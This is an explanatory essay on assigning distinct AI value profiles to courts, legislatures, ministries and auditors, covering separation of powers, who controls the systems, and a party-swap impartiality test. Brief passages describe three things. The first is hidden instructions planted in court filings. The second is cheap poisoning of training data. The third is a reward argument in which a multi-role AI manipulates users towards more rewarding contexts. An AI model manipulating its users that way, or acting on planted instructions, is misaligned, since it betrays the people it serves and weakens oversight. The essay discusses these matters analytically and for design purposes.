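# Separate AI value profiles for courts, legislatures, executive agencies and audit bodies

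## What a value profile is and which bodies would have one

A value profile is the set of priorities, limits and default behaviours deliberately given to an AI system for one public body's work. The proposal behind the term is that the parts of a government should use AI systems with different values, each matching the duty of the body it serves. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have put forward one version of it. Courts would have impartial systems and legislatures deliberative ones. Executive agencies (the ministries and departments under the government of the day) would have systems that defer to their superiors within the law. Audit bodies, which check how others spend money or use power, would have sceptical ones. No government appears to have adopted such a scheme, so any example has to be invented.

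A ministry stops a man's housing benefit because it never received a form due on 1 March. He says he posted the form in February. The case file holds his letters, the ministry's decision, the regulation, and a two-line internal note about a backlog in the ministry's mail room that month. A judge, a member of the legislature, a ministry official and a government auditor each give the file to an AI assistant with the same request, "Summarise this dispute between a citizen and a ministry."

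- The judge needs each side's case in terms that side would accept, with the agreed facts apart from the contested ones. A good summary states the legal question (does the deadline run to posting or to receipt?) and leaves it open. If the man has no lawyer, his argument should come out as clearly as the ministry's, though the summary should not invent a better one for him.
- The legislator cannot decide the case and has little use for a draft verdict. What helps is anything the case reveals about the rule: whether the statute deals with lost post, how many other people it may have caught, what a change would cost, who would object and why.
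- The official needs to know where the ministry stands, which provision it acted under and when the next reply falls due. This summary can take the ministry's side in the way that a good in-house lawyer does, and for that very reason the mail-room note belongs near the top, since it may mean that the decision was unlawful.
- For the auditor, the ministry's account is a claim to check. The summary should list what the file lacks, such as the mail log and the number of other forms that arrived late, and suggest what to ask for next.

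All four summaries use the same facts and include the mail-room note. They differ in what comes first and whose statements count as evidence.

A value profile fills in what users leave out of their requests. A careful user could get much of the same help by typing a longer request, which is a fair objection to profiles, but people rarely spell out everything they want, and they sometimes ask for the wrong thing. Suppose the judge's clerk, short of time, asks for a version without the ministry's internal documents. An assistant with a suitable profile would comply but add that this leaves out the man's best evidence, which an assistant without a profile might not mention.

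### What the term covers

Priorities settle which consideration wins when two conflict; for the judge's assistant, treating the parties evenly might come before brevity. Limits are things the system declines to do even on request. Defaults are what it does when nobody has given an instruction. Every model also has leanings that its developer never chose, but these are not a profile because a profile is set deliberately. The profile owner is the public body with authority to approve and change the profile.

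AI companies already write documents with this structure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, sorts instructions by level of authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fairly small set of hard rules that neither customers nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can.

It is easy to confuse a value profile with four other things that a public body might set up around an AI system:

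- Access rights fix which files the system can read. An auditor's assistant with access to every ledger in the ministry may still accept the ministry's explanations at face value.
- A use policy is a set of rules for people, for example that clerks may not upload sealed documents. OpenAI draws the same line: its usage policies cover what people do with its products, and the Model Spec covers the model.
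- A persona is a manner of speaking. An assistant can have the voice of a courteous court clerk and still slant every summary towards the state.
- A knowledge base is a collection of documents that the system can search, such as past judgments. It affects what the system can cite, and leaves open how it weighs one party's account against the other's.

The boundary between a value profile and a persona is the least clear of these, since tone can carry a slant. OpenAI's scheme offers one way to draw it. Under it, context alone can change tone and style, but only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness and objectivity, so any departure from them stays visible. A value profile mostly concerns the behaviour that only an explicit instruction can change.

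### Where the values sit

An AI system's behaviour comes from several layers, not from a single "values" setting that an official could open and read. It matters a lot which layer contains the profile.

The base model is the general-purpose model that later steps adapt for particular users. Its developer shapes it through the choice of training data and architecture (Frazier 2026, *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*), and increasingly by training it towards a model constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Fine-tuning is further training that alters the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A developer might, for instance, train a model on thousands of summaries that experienced court clerks judged fair. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every user request, such as "present both parties' arguments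 at similar length". Output filters are separate programs that inspect the model's answer and block or alter it before the user sees it.

The speeds in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer | Months, usually with a new release | Careful testers, and readers of the developer's published documents if those changed too |
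| Fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone with the weights or access to a training service | Days to weeks | People who run the same tests before and after |
| System prompt | Whoever administers the deployment: vendor, contractor or IT department | Minutes | People who can see the prompt's history, which often excludes the user |
| Output filters | The vendor or whoever hosts the system | Minutes to days | Users, when a filter blocks an answer; hardly anyone, when it trims one |

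The system prompt is the natural place for a value profile, because it takes little work to write and anyone who can read can review it. For the same reasons, it is the easiest layer to tamper with. Its force also depends on who holds which position among the parties instructing the model. OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those from developers (the firms or offices that build a product on the model), then those from users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise distinguishes three principals, meaning parties whose instructions the system is meant to act on. *Claude's new constitution* lists them as Anthropic, the operators who build on its service, and the end users.

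If a justice ministry's IT office sets up the assistant for the courts, the office has the developer's role and the judge is only a user. Under OpenAI's ordering, the ministry's standing instructions would, within the company's hard rules, override the judge's requests wherever the two conflict.

Those hard rules protect the judge less than one might expect, because they mostly prohibit help with catastrophic or physical harm, breaches of law, and attempts to subvert the ordering itself. Objectivity is a default, and OpenAI allows developers and users to steer even the point of view of an answer. The company promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT, and not an assistant that a government contractor builds on the same model. So the even-handedness of the judge's summary would depend heavily on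 whoever writes the system prompt.

Changes lower down are slower and harder to see. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it would stop writing a blog post for every update and would instead post each version on a public site. That is reasonable for a software company, but a court that wants to know about changes has to assign someone to check the site, and that person would learn only about changes to the text. OpenAI writes the document to run up to three months ahead of its models, and concedes that training can lag behind the text or teach behaviour that contradicts it. A change to a model's weights doesn't appear in the text, so only testing can detect it.

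Some AI models already depart from their vendor's general statement of values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) applies to Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some of the company's models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" the document. This remark is not evidence that any vendor has built a model around the duty of a court or an auditor.

### Which bodies, and why their duties differ

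The case for different profiles starts from the separation of powers, the principle that different institutions should make the law, carry it out and decide disputes under it. The chapter *The Classic Concept* describes a "pure" form of the principle, in which each branch keeps to its own function and no person serves in more than one. Hardly any country follows this form. The American constitution gives the president a veto over legislation and the Senate a say over appointments, because its framers wanted the branches to be separate but able to check one another.

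The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025), argues that the familiar phrase bundles together six prohibitions:

- The legislature may not exercise executive power.
- The legislature may not exercise judicial power.
- The executive may not exercise legislative power.
- The executive may not exercise judicial power.
- The courts may not exercise legislative power.
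- The courts may not exercise executive power.

Sunstein insists on analysing these rules one by one because the reasons behind them differ. The legislature may not execute the law, so when Congress makes something a crime, a different institution decides whether to prosecute, and citizens benefit because two bodies must agree. The executive may not judge because an agency that interprets the law governing its own actions is often judging its own case. In the housing-benefit case, for example, if the ministry decides that the deadline runs to receipt, it has read the regulation in its own favour. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which Sunstein discusses, gives American courts the final say on such questions but lets them give weight to the agency's view.

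"Respect the separation of powers" is far too vague an instruction for an AI system, because it requires different behaviour in different bodies. A ministry's assistant needs to flag legal readings that happen to suit the ministry, while a legislator's assistant needs to avoid saying who should win an individual dispute. A test for one behaviour would miss failures of the other.

Sunstein cautions that each of the six prohibitions rests on a judgement about how institutions are likely to perform and is not a logical truth. He can imagine conditions in which such a judgement would be wrong, for example if courts read their own policy preferences into the constitution. He also notes that the American executive exercises a great deal of judicial power. A value profile derived from one of these prohibitions therefore depends on an empirical claim about the institution, which may be false in a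 given country.

Parliamentary systems pose a more basic problem for the scheme because their executives and legislatures overlap. In the chapter "The Cabinet" of *The English Constitution*, the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot wrote that the "efficient secret" of British government was the "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative powers. He described the Cabinet as a committee that the legislature selects from people it trusts to run the country, with the unusual power to dissolve the assembly that created it. Around a third of the members of the House of Commons are still ministers or hold unpaid government positions, according to the CPA Parliamentary Academy, the training arm of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. Law Wales, an official guide to the law of Wales, describes the United Kingdom as one of many countries whose institutions share some functions instead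 of keeping them strictly separate.

A minister in such a system might use both the ministry's assistant and parliament's on the same bill. The two profiles can still differ, since the minister asks for different things in each role. But the legislature is not separate from the executive, so if the opposition is to trust parliament's assistant, its profile owner would have to be someone other than the governing majority. That might be a cross-party committee or the parliamentary administration.

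Audit bodies fit awkwardly for the opposite reason, since they belong to none of the three classical functions. In the United States, the audit body is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), headed by the Comptroller General. According to a Justice Department opinion, statute makes the office independent of the executive departments, and Congress has declared it part of the legislative branch. That position limits its powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not entrust the execution of the laws to an officer who answers only to Congress. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive, argued in 1991 that the Comptroller General's interpretations of law do not bind the executive. That conclusion serves the executive's interests, but it still suggests that an auditor's AI assistant should be free to challenge a ministry's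 reading of the law and should present the result as the audit body's opinion, never as a ruling.

Independent agencies, which legislatures set up to regulate at some distance from elected leaders, are the hardest case, and their position in the United States changed this summer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes binding rules, enforces them, and hears cases in-house, so it does something like the work of a legislature, an executive agency and a court. Congress had protected its commissioners from dismissal without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 29 June, striking down that protection and overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported it. The majority reasoned that the president must be able to remove officers who exercise the president's power. The Court left some questions open, including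 those about the Federal Reserve, bodies that exercise no executive power, and the specialised courts that Congress creates outside the ordinary judiciary.

The effect reaches well beyond one commission. *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, repeats a list from Justice Sotomayor's dissent of agencies whose protections are now in doubt. The list includes the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

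An FTC official who decides a case in-house needs an assistant about as impartial as a judge's. But the commissioners who would approve its profile now serve at the president's pleasure. If profiles are assigned by body, the official gets an executive agency's deferential assistant for a judge's task. If they are assigned by task, somebody has to guarantee an impartial profile inside an institution that the president controls. The second arrangement seems better for the citizen whose case is being decided, but it is more fragile.

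Whether the four assistants in the housing-benefit case could work outside an invented example depends on what each body's duty requires of a system, in terms precise enough to train towards and test. It also depends on who buys the system, and so writes the contract and appoints the administrator, and on who can change it after delivery, whether or not the judge or the auditor finds out.

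## The proposal and the argument for it

The idea of fitting AI systems to the separate parts of a government began as a question about access. In *AGI and the division of powers within government*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen imagined an AI system that could evaluate regulations better than human analysts, sometimes beat asset markets and write better Supreme Court opinions. He asked who in government could use it if it were expensive or if national security rules restricted access. He also asked whether any member of the House of Representatives could question it, whether incumbents would then have a large advantage over challengers, and whether the president could call it a weapon and veto other people's access. For Britain, he asked whether the opposition would have equal use of it and whether people would found small parties just to qualify.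 Cowen did not answer these questions or discuss whether the system should behave differently depending on who was using it.

His questions have since become practical. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let roughly 70 more organisations use its Mythos model. Some officials feared this would leave too little computing power for the government's own use, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what its policy was on limiting access to advanced models (MeriTalk, *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices had chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced tools.

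In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholars O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) start from the same imbalance. They expect advances in AI to strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. A government can control data centres and model weights far more easily than a workforce with opinions of its own, and the executive can act as one body, while Congress cannot. Their research agenda consists mostly of questions. They ask whether the courts need faster development of their own AI tools to close the gap, "without compromising other judicial values", whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft a law quickly when an abuse comes to light, and whether a system could audit the executive's AI without revealing secrets.

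In these questions, O'Keefe and colleagues treat judicial values as something a new tool must not damage, and do not propose building them into it. They come closer to value profiles when they ask whether designers could make the executive's own systems comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress. That overlaps with the idea of law-following AI, meaning systems designed to refuse illegal actions even when their principal orders them.

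Only Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, ask for distinct values outright. They do so in one paragraph of a short essay, which mainly argues that advanced intelligence will come from many interacting minds rather than a single giant one. They write that governments will need AI systems with "distinct, explicitly invested values", and they name transparency, equity and due process. These systems would check the AI of private companies and of other branches of government, which would check them in return. In their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm for discriminatory effects, and a judicial AI evaluates whether an executive AI's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. They do not set out which body should have which values, who would approve them or how anyone would test for them, so matching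 impartiality to courts and scepticism to auditors goes a step beyond what they wrote.

Some technical papers use the three branches of government as a model for designing AI systems. Chang (2025), in *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, divides a single AI system into three parts. The language model that generates text is the executive, a component called DIKE is the legislature and sets ethical guardrails, and another called ERIS is the judiciary and interprets them in context. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, apply the separation of powers to an online economy of AI agents that belong to many different owners. The agents write operating rules as smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), ordinary software executes them, and humans adjudicate, since every agent traces back to a responsible person. Neither design is meant for a real court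 or parliament. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) is closer to public law, but it aims to build principles of judicial review into AI systems, not to equip judges.

None of these writers sets out a full argument for separate value profiles. Pieced together from their work and from related research, it has four premises:

1. Courts, legislatures, executive agencies and audit bodies have different duties.
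2. An AI system that does a body's work must carry that body's duties.
3. A system that all the bodies share, or that the executive has tuned, weakens the independence of the others.
4. Distinct profiles would produce real checks between the bodies.

### The bodies have different duties

Hardly anyone disputes that the branches of government should be kept apart when people run them, but the argument may not carry over to AI. Many of the rules that separate the branches guard against human failings, such as a ministry's habit of reading the law in its own favour. An AI system with no career or budget to protect might not need the same separation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) includes a version of this argument: if developers truly aligned AI systems to the public good, overseeing their decisions would be less necessary. One well-aligned model could then serve both judges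 and ministries, and using four separate profiles would only lead it away from the right answer.

The difficulty lies in the phrase "the public good". In the case of the man whose benefit form went missing, a rule that puts the risk of lost post on claimants keeps administration cheap, while a rule that puts it on the ministry spares people like him. Better alignment doesn't make the choice between them a technical question, and the legislature exists to settle it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* itself warns of "values laundering", in which an AI system resolves such a tradeoff and its apparent neutrality hides the choice. For the most politically weighty cases, it proposes that AI lay out the tradeoffs and the likely winners and losers, and leave the decision to democratic institutions.

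Officials and judges would also have different duties if all of them were honest. An official should apply the ministry's lawful policy even if she thinks it harsh, while a judge should give that policy no weight beyond what the law gives it. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) explains this difference without appealing to vice. It treats the three branches as functions in a process of collective reasoning. If one actor both directs action and interprets the rules, it can end up interpreting them to fit what it has already committed to doing. An AI system that planned a round of benefit suspensions and then interpreted the regulation could go wrong in the same way. This is only an analogy, but it gives a reason to keep the two jobs apart that doesn't depend on human ambition.

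The premise seems sound, then, although, as the Federal Trade Commission's mixture of work shows, it fits tasks better than bodies.

### A system that does a body's work must carry its duties

The proposal's premise concerns AI systems that choose what to put first, what to leave out and whose statements to treat as evidence. Software for transcribing hearings has little need for judicial values.

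The proposal's best theoretical support comes from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Most practical work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) tries to match the preferences of a user or developer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences change, are often incomplete, and are sometimes unacceptable. They add that the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not really aim at preferences anyway. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate higher. But the raters judge answers against standards of helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, which may have little to do with what they want for themselves. So developers already train models to a standard for the role of an assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to say so openly, and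 to choose standards that suit each role.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that when a system affects people whose interests conflict, those people should negotiate the standard for its role. In a court, a profile built on the judge's preferences might produce short summaries that repeat the ministry's account, if that is what the judge likes. A standard for the role has to be one that the claimant and the ministry could both accept. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the idea and asks for fair deliberation among stakeholders about the standards for each model's role. Applying this idea to branches of government is an inference, because the examples in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* are general assistants and self-driving cars.

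The opposing view is that a good general model can take any role on instruction, much as a competent lawyer can draft for either side. On this view, a court would need only a page of instructions. Developers already work this way. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts in which more than 90% contained role or identity instructions.

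Evans and colleagues lend this view some support, though this is in tension with their call for distinct values. In the paragraph before that call, they write that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fulfil a role protocol. They argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, whoever fills them. If so, the same model could fill every slot. The two claims are compatible if the values belong to the slot. The role protocol for a judge's assistant would then require any model in that role to be impartial. But the courtroom analogy understates how much it matters who the judge is, since courts require judges to have years of legal training and to step aside when they have a stake in the case.

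Experiments on role instructions give mixed results.

- In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), a prompt that named a value strengthened the expression of every value in the test. Conformity, perhaps the nearest of them to an agency's deference, improved less than most.
- *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) reports that a method grounded in the psychology of human values can give a model a coherent value structure.
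- Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models one-sentence identities such as "You are a tax accountant." and then surveyed their beliefs. The sentences barely moved broad beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, but they shifted some narrower ones, and the accountant prompt moved answers towards hierarchical authority. A 171-word prompt that set out a whole outlook moved more than half the positions in the worldview survey.
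- Sampedro Mazon and colleagues followed occupational roles through conversations of 30 turns, and the models expressed the role less and less as the conversation went on. Injecting a representation of the role directly into the model's internal activations, on top of the prompt, strengthened single answers but did not slow the decline.

A written profile of some length would probably have much more effect than a job title, at least at the start of a session. It is less clear whether the effect would last. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested two small open models, and larger ones may hold a role better, but a clerk working through a long case file could easily reach 30 turns in an afternoon.

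Instructions can also fail to override a model's own leanings. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case and varied how sympathetic the defendant looked and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, whereas professional judges in the same experiment showed the reverse pattern. To make the model act more like a human judge, Posner and Saran then asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Newer models may follow such instructions more readily. Many people would also say that GPT-4o performed a judge's duty better than the human judges did, so the experiment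 is evidence about the limits of prompting but leaves open what a court's profile should contain.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a further problem for a single system that switches between roles. Suppose its developer trains it on a reward R(s, c), where s is the situation and c is the context, for instance the system prompt in force. Within each context the system does what that context rewards. But if its objective is the total over time,

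U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T),

it also has an incentive to enter, and stay in, the contexts that pay more. To take invented numbers, say that a balanced summary for a court earns 0.6 on average, because the two sides rarely both approve, and a ministry brief earns 0.9. Five of each earn 7.5. If the system can nudge court staff into asking for something more like a brief on two of the five occasions, the total rises to 8.1. The system would gain by drawing users away from the role that they had assigned to it.

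The suggested remedy is to give the system preferences only among courses of action that pass through the same contexts at the same times, so that it has no reason to prefer being a ministry's assistant to being a court's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale, and think switching by mode or system prompt may be adequate for sufficiently bounded systems. A tool that summarises one file and stops is probably bounded enough, but an agent that works for months across a whole justice system might not be.

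Each body needs its own standard of good work, but a separate model is only one way to meet it. For short tasks, a well-written page of instructions may be enough.

### A shared or executive-tuned system weakens independence

Courts and ministries already share statute books, legal databases and sometimes buildings. Nobody thinks a shared law library makes judges subordinate to the ministry. A single well-tested AI assistant would be cheaper than four and might give everyone the same facts, and judges would still make the decisions.

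Unlike a library, an AI assistant selects and phrases the material it summarises, which can affect what people care about while they decide. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 200 American adults, in which the researchers fixed their plan beforehand. Participants who reasoned about a decision with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini shifted towards personal focus relative to a comparison group without interactive AI. The instructions given to the models did not mention values, and the shift had receded by the next task. Even a temporary shift matters if it happens while someone is forming a judgement. Judges may well shift less than the participants did, because their training teaches them to set their own priorities aside.

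All three products pushed people in the same direction, so a court may not be able to protect its independence just by buying from a different vendor than the ministry does. If the vendors' defaults lean the same way, the court has to find out what the lean is and correct it, which amounts to writing a value profile.

An assistant tuned by the executive is a more serious problem. A justice ministry that ran the courts' assistant could change what judges see first in every file without touching their tenure or pay. The judges might never find out, since system prompts are usually hidden from outsiders, as *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out. The argument's premise is strong in this case. If the bodies merely share a system that nobody deliberately tunes, the harm is more likely to be a mistake they all make than a loss of independence.

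A value profile would not protect a court from losing access to the AI system. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Any court that relied on either model would have lost it for more than two weeks because of a dispute it was not involved in.

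### Distinct profiles would produce real checks

The proposal conflates the values a system has with who controls it, and a thought experiment helps to separate them. In a case close to the one that Evans and colleagues describe, a ministry's AI system reviews benefit suspensions before they go out, and a court's system later reviews them for lawfulness. Each system on its own misses 20% of unlawful suspensions. The assumptions are that the two systems miss the same cases if they have the same profile, and that their misses are unrelated if their profiles differ.

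In one arrangement the ministry's IT office administers both systems, and in the other the court administers its own. During the year, 100 suspensions are unlawful because of honest errors. The minister also orders every system under the ministry's control to approve 50 others that he knows are unlawful. The table shows how many unlawful suspensions get past both systems. All the figures are invented.

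| | The ministry controls both systems | The court controls its own |
|---|---|---|
| Same profile | 20 of the 100 honest errors; all 50 of the minister's | 20 of the 100 honest errors; 10 of the minister's 50 |
| Different profiles | 4 of the 100 honest errors; all 50 of the minister's | 4 of the 100 honest errors; 10 of the minister's 50 |

Changing the profiles affects only the honest errors, while changing who controls the systems affects only the minister's cases. If the profiles differ but one party controls every system, the court's system provides a useful second check until that party has a strong enough motive to edit it. Chang's three-part design has much the same weakness if one developer controls all the parts. They may catch each other's mistakes, but the developer can alter any of them.

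The estimate of four honest errors is too optimistic if both profiles run on the same base model, since models tend to share errors. Separate profiles also help somewhat against bad faith. If the court's system has the same profile as the ministry's, the ministry can test the minister's 50 suspensions on its own copy and reword them until they pass. A different profile makes that test less reliable, especially if the ministry can't read the court's profile.

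Still, who controls the AI matters most for the kind of abuse that checks and balances are usually meant to prevent. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes an American federal health programme that uses AI in deciding whether to authorise treatment in advance. Critics call it a bounty on denying care. The same kind of system could also be used to approve necessary treatment faster, and whoever sets the policy chooses between the two uses.

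Madison also emphasized control in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. Each department of government, he wrote, should have "a will of its own". Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. He made an exception for judges, because their permanent tenure would soon free them from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. Above all, he argued, officeholders need both the constitutional means and the "personal motives" to resist encroachment by other departments. For example, a senator has a personal motive to defend the Senate's powers because her own power depends on them.

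Much of Madison's argument has an equivalent for AI systems. Choosing the model resembles appointing an official, and paying for the licence and computing resembles paying a salary, so a court that leaves both to the ministry gives up the independence Madison wanted it to keep. But the personal motive to defend that independence has no equivalent, because a court's AI assistant loses nothing when the court loses power. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly observe that executive officials who receive an unlawful order may fear prosecution under a later president or have moral commitments of their own, while AI systems will by default face none of these incentives.

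Evans and colleagues invoke the American founders and write that power must check power. But they propose to install opposing values, while Madison relied on "opposite and rival interests". He meant these interests to make up for "the defect of better motives", because he assumed that officeholders' values would sometimes fail.

Supporters of the proposal could reply that Madison was writing about people, whose motives nobody could draft or inspect in advance, whereas AI developers can do a little of both with their systems. Rose Hadshar, in notes on the forum LessWrong, suggests that in future some checks could consist of rules that AI systems are trained to follow and can be verified to follow, together with rules about how those rules may change. If outsiders could reliably verify that a court's system would stay impartial whatever anyone told it, its values would provide part of the check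 that ambition provides now. Verification that reliable does not exist yet, and the rules about changing the rules bring back the question of who has the power to change them. Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity gives a crude answer, in which the agents write the rules for their own work but only humans can set the terms on which the system evaluates them.

The motive therefore has to come from people, namely the judges or auditors who would lose standing if their system became too lenient. They can act on it only if they notice the change and have the authority to reverse it. In a parliamentary system, different people may hold the motive and the authority. The opposition has strong reason to resist ministers but may have no say over the software, while the parliamentary officials who run it may not want a conflict. A cross-party committee would combine motive and authority only if its opposition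 members could block a change to the profile.

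## Impartiality: a profile for courts

The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct give judges a widely accepted definition of impartiality. Senior judges from several countries completed the principles in 2002, and the United Nations has since commended them to its member states. They require a judge to act without favour, bias or prejudice, both in the process of reaching a decision and in the decision itself. A judge must also step aside when a reasonable observer might doubt that they can decide impartially. The requirement about process matters most for an AI assistant, because it normally doesn't make the decision but does choose what the judge reads first.

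The Bangalore Principles treat independence and impartiality as separate values. Independence concerns outside pressure on the judge, and impartiality concerns the judge's attitude to the parties. A judge protected from ministers may still be biased against tenants, and a judge whom a minister can dismiss may still be fair in a dispute between neighbours. An AI system's independence depends on who can change it, so testing its answers cannot establish that it is independent.

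Political neutrality is also different from impartiality. A model that treats left and right even-handedly on immigration may still favour a ministry's account over a claimant's. And an impartial judge often has to apply a statute that one party passed over the other's objections, without interpreting it as a compromise between them.

Consistency is the quality people most often mistake for impartiality, because it is easy to measure. A system that finds for the ministry every time is perfectly consistent but not impartial. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with human judges on sentencing and finds that every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the researchers reasonably used that average as a modest benchmark. But if the judges as a group were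 too harsh on one kind of defendant, a model that stayed near their average would be too.

### Four behaviours a court could test

The definition sets four requirements. The result should stay the same when the parties swap names. The assistant should not give the government extra credit because of its status. It should not rely on material from one side that the other side has not seen. The reasons it gives should be the ones that led to its answer.

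Judges avoid private contact with one party, but an AI assistant can have such contact without the court intending it. A web search may return the ministry's page on how it interprets the deadline. A system with shared memory may carry over notes from a ministry official's session, or a party may hide instructions to the model in a filing. To test for this, the court could place a ministry memo that the claimant never received where the assistant can find it, and check whether the assistant's summary uses the memo without flagging it.

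Contamination during training is harder to catch. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, one speaker cited a paper by Google researchers on how cheaply an outsider can plant a false fact in a model. Spending $60 on expired web domains, or editing Wikipedia entries in Slovak, may be enough. A court would have little chance of detecting the contamination from the assistant's answers.

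A model's reasons are difficult to test because it can write a good justification for an answer it reached in some other way. In an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner said, "It's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions." He thinks human judges have a similar problem, since published opinions do not always reveal how a judge reached the result. With a model, though, the court can rerun the case. If the assistant attributes its view of the lost benefit form to the note about the mail-room backlog, staff can delete the note and ask again. If the answer doesn't change, the stated reason probably had little influence on it, although some cases have two reasons that are each sufficient.

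The rule against extra credit for the government needs an exception, because the law sometimes grants it. American judges apply a "presumption of regularity", the assumption that officials did their jobs properly and in good faith. This presumption is under strain. ProPublica reviewed hundreds of cases from President Trump's second term in which judges criticised Justice Department lawyers, and found more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption, according to a July 2026 article that Techdirt republished. An assistant that applied the presumption as judges did five years ago would now be out of step with many of them, but dropping it entirely would ignore the law. A profile could require the assistant to state when it is relying on the presumption, so that the judge can decide whether the government still deserves it in that case.

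### The party-swap test

Suppose a court wants to know whether its AI assistant favours the government as such. It collects 1,000 case files whose outcome should not legally depend on whether a party is a public body, such as disputes over late deliveries of office furniture. Staff prepare two versions of each file, identical except that the buyer is the Ministry of Housing in one and an unnamed company in the other. The assistant reads each version in a fresh session and states which side has the better case.

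| | Favours the buyer when it is an unnamed company | Favours the supplier when the buyer is an unnamed company |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours the buyer when it is the ministry** | 430 | 40 |
| **Favours the supplier when the buyer is the ministry** | 15 | 515 |

In 945 pairs the name made no difference. In the other 55 the answer changed, 40 times in the ministry's favour and 15 times against it. Models give somewhat different answers from one run to the next, so a few changes prove nothing. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, asks whether the changes lean in one direction. If the name had no effect, the 55 changes should split roughly evenly, 27 or 28 each way. With b = 40 and c = 15, the statistic is

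χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 11.4 or more less than one time in a thousand. The court can be fairly confident that naming the ministry shifts the assistant's answers in the ministry's favour.

The statistic does not measure the size of the effect. The ministry wins 470 cases under its own name and 445 without it, a difference of 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 points. The court decides whether that difference is tolerable, and it should set a threshold before it runs the test. Significance also depends heavily on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs and changes at about the same rate, perhaps 4 one way and 2 the other, the statistic would be 0.7 and the court would find no significant difference.

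The test also does not identify the cause. The assistant may trust ministries, or it may distrust companies that a file does not name. A third version with a named private company would help distinguish these explanations.

The 945 unchanged pairs don't show that the assistant is fair either, because the test detects only bias triggered by the name. An assistant that always preferred the better-written brief would pass, and ministries usually have lawyers while benefit claimants often don't. The court would need separate pairs that vary whether a party has a lawyer. It should expect problems there, because *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that human judges may see people who represent themselves as less competent.

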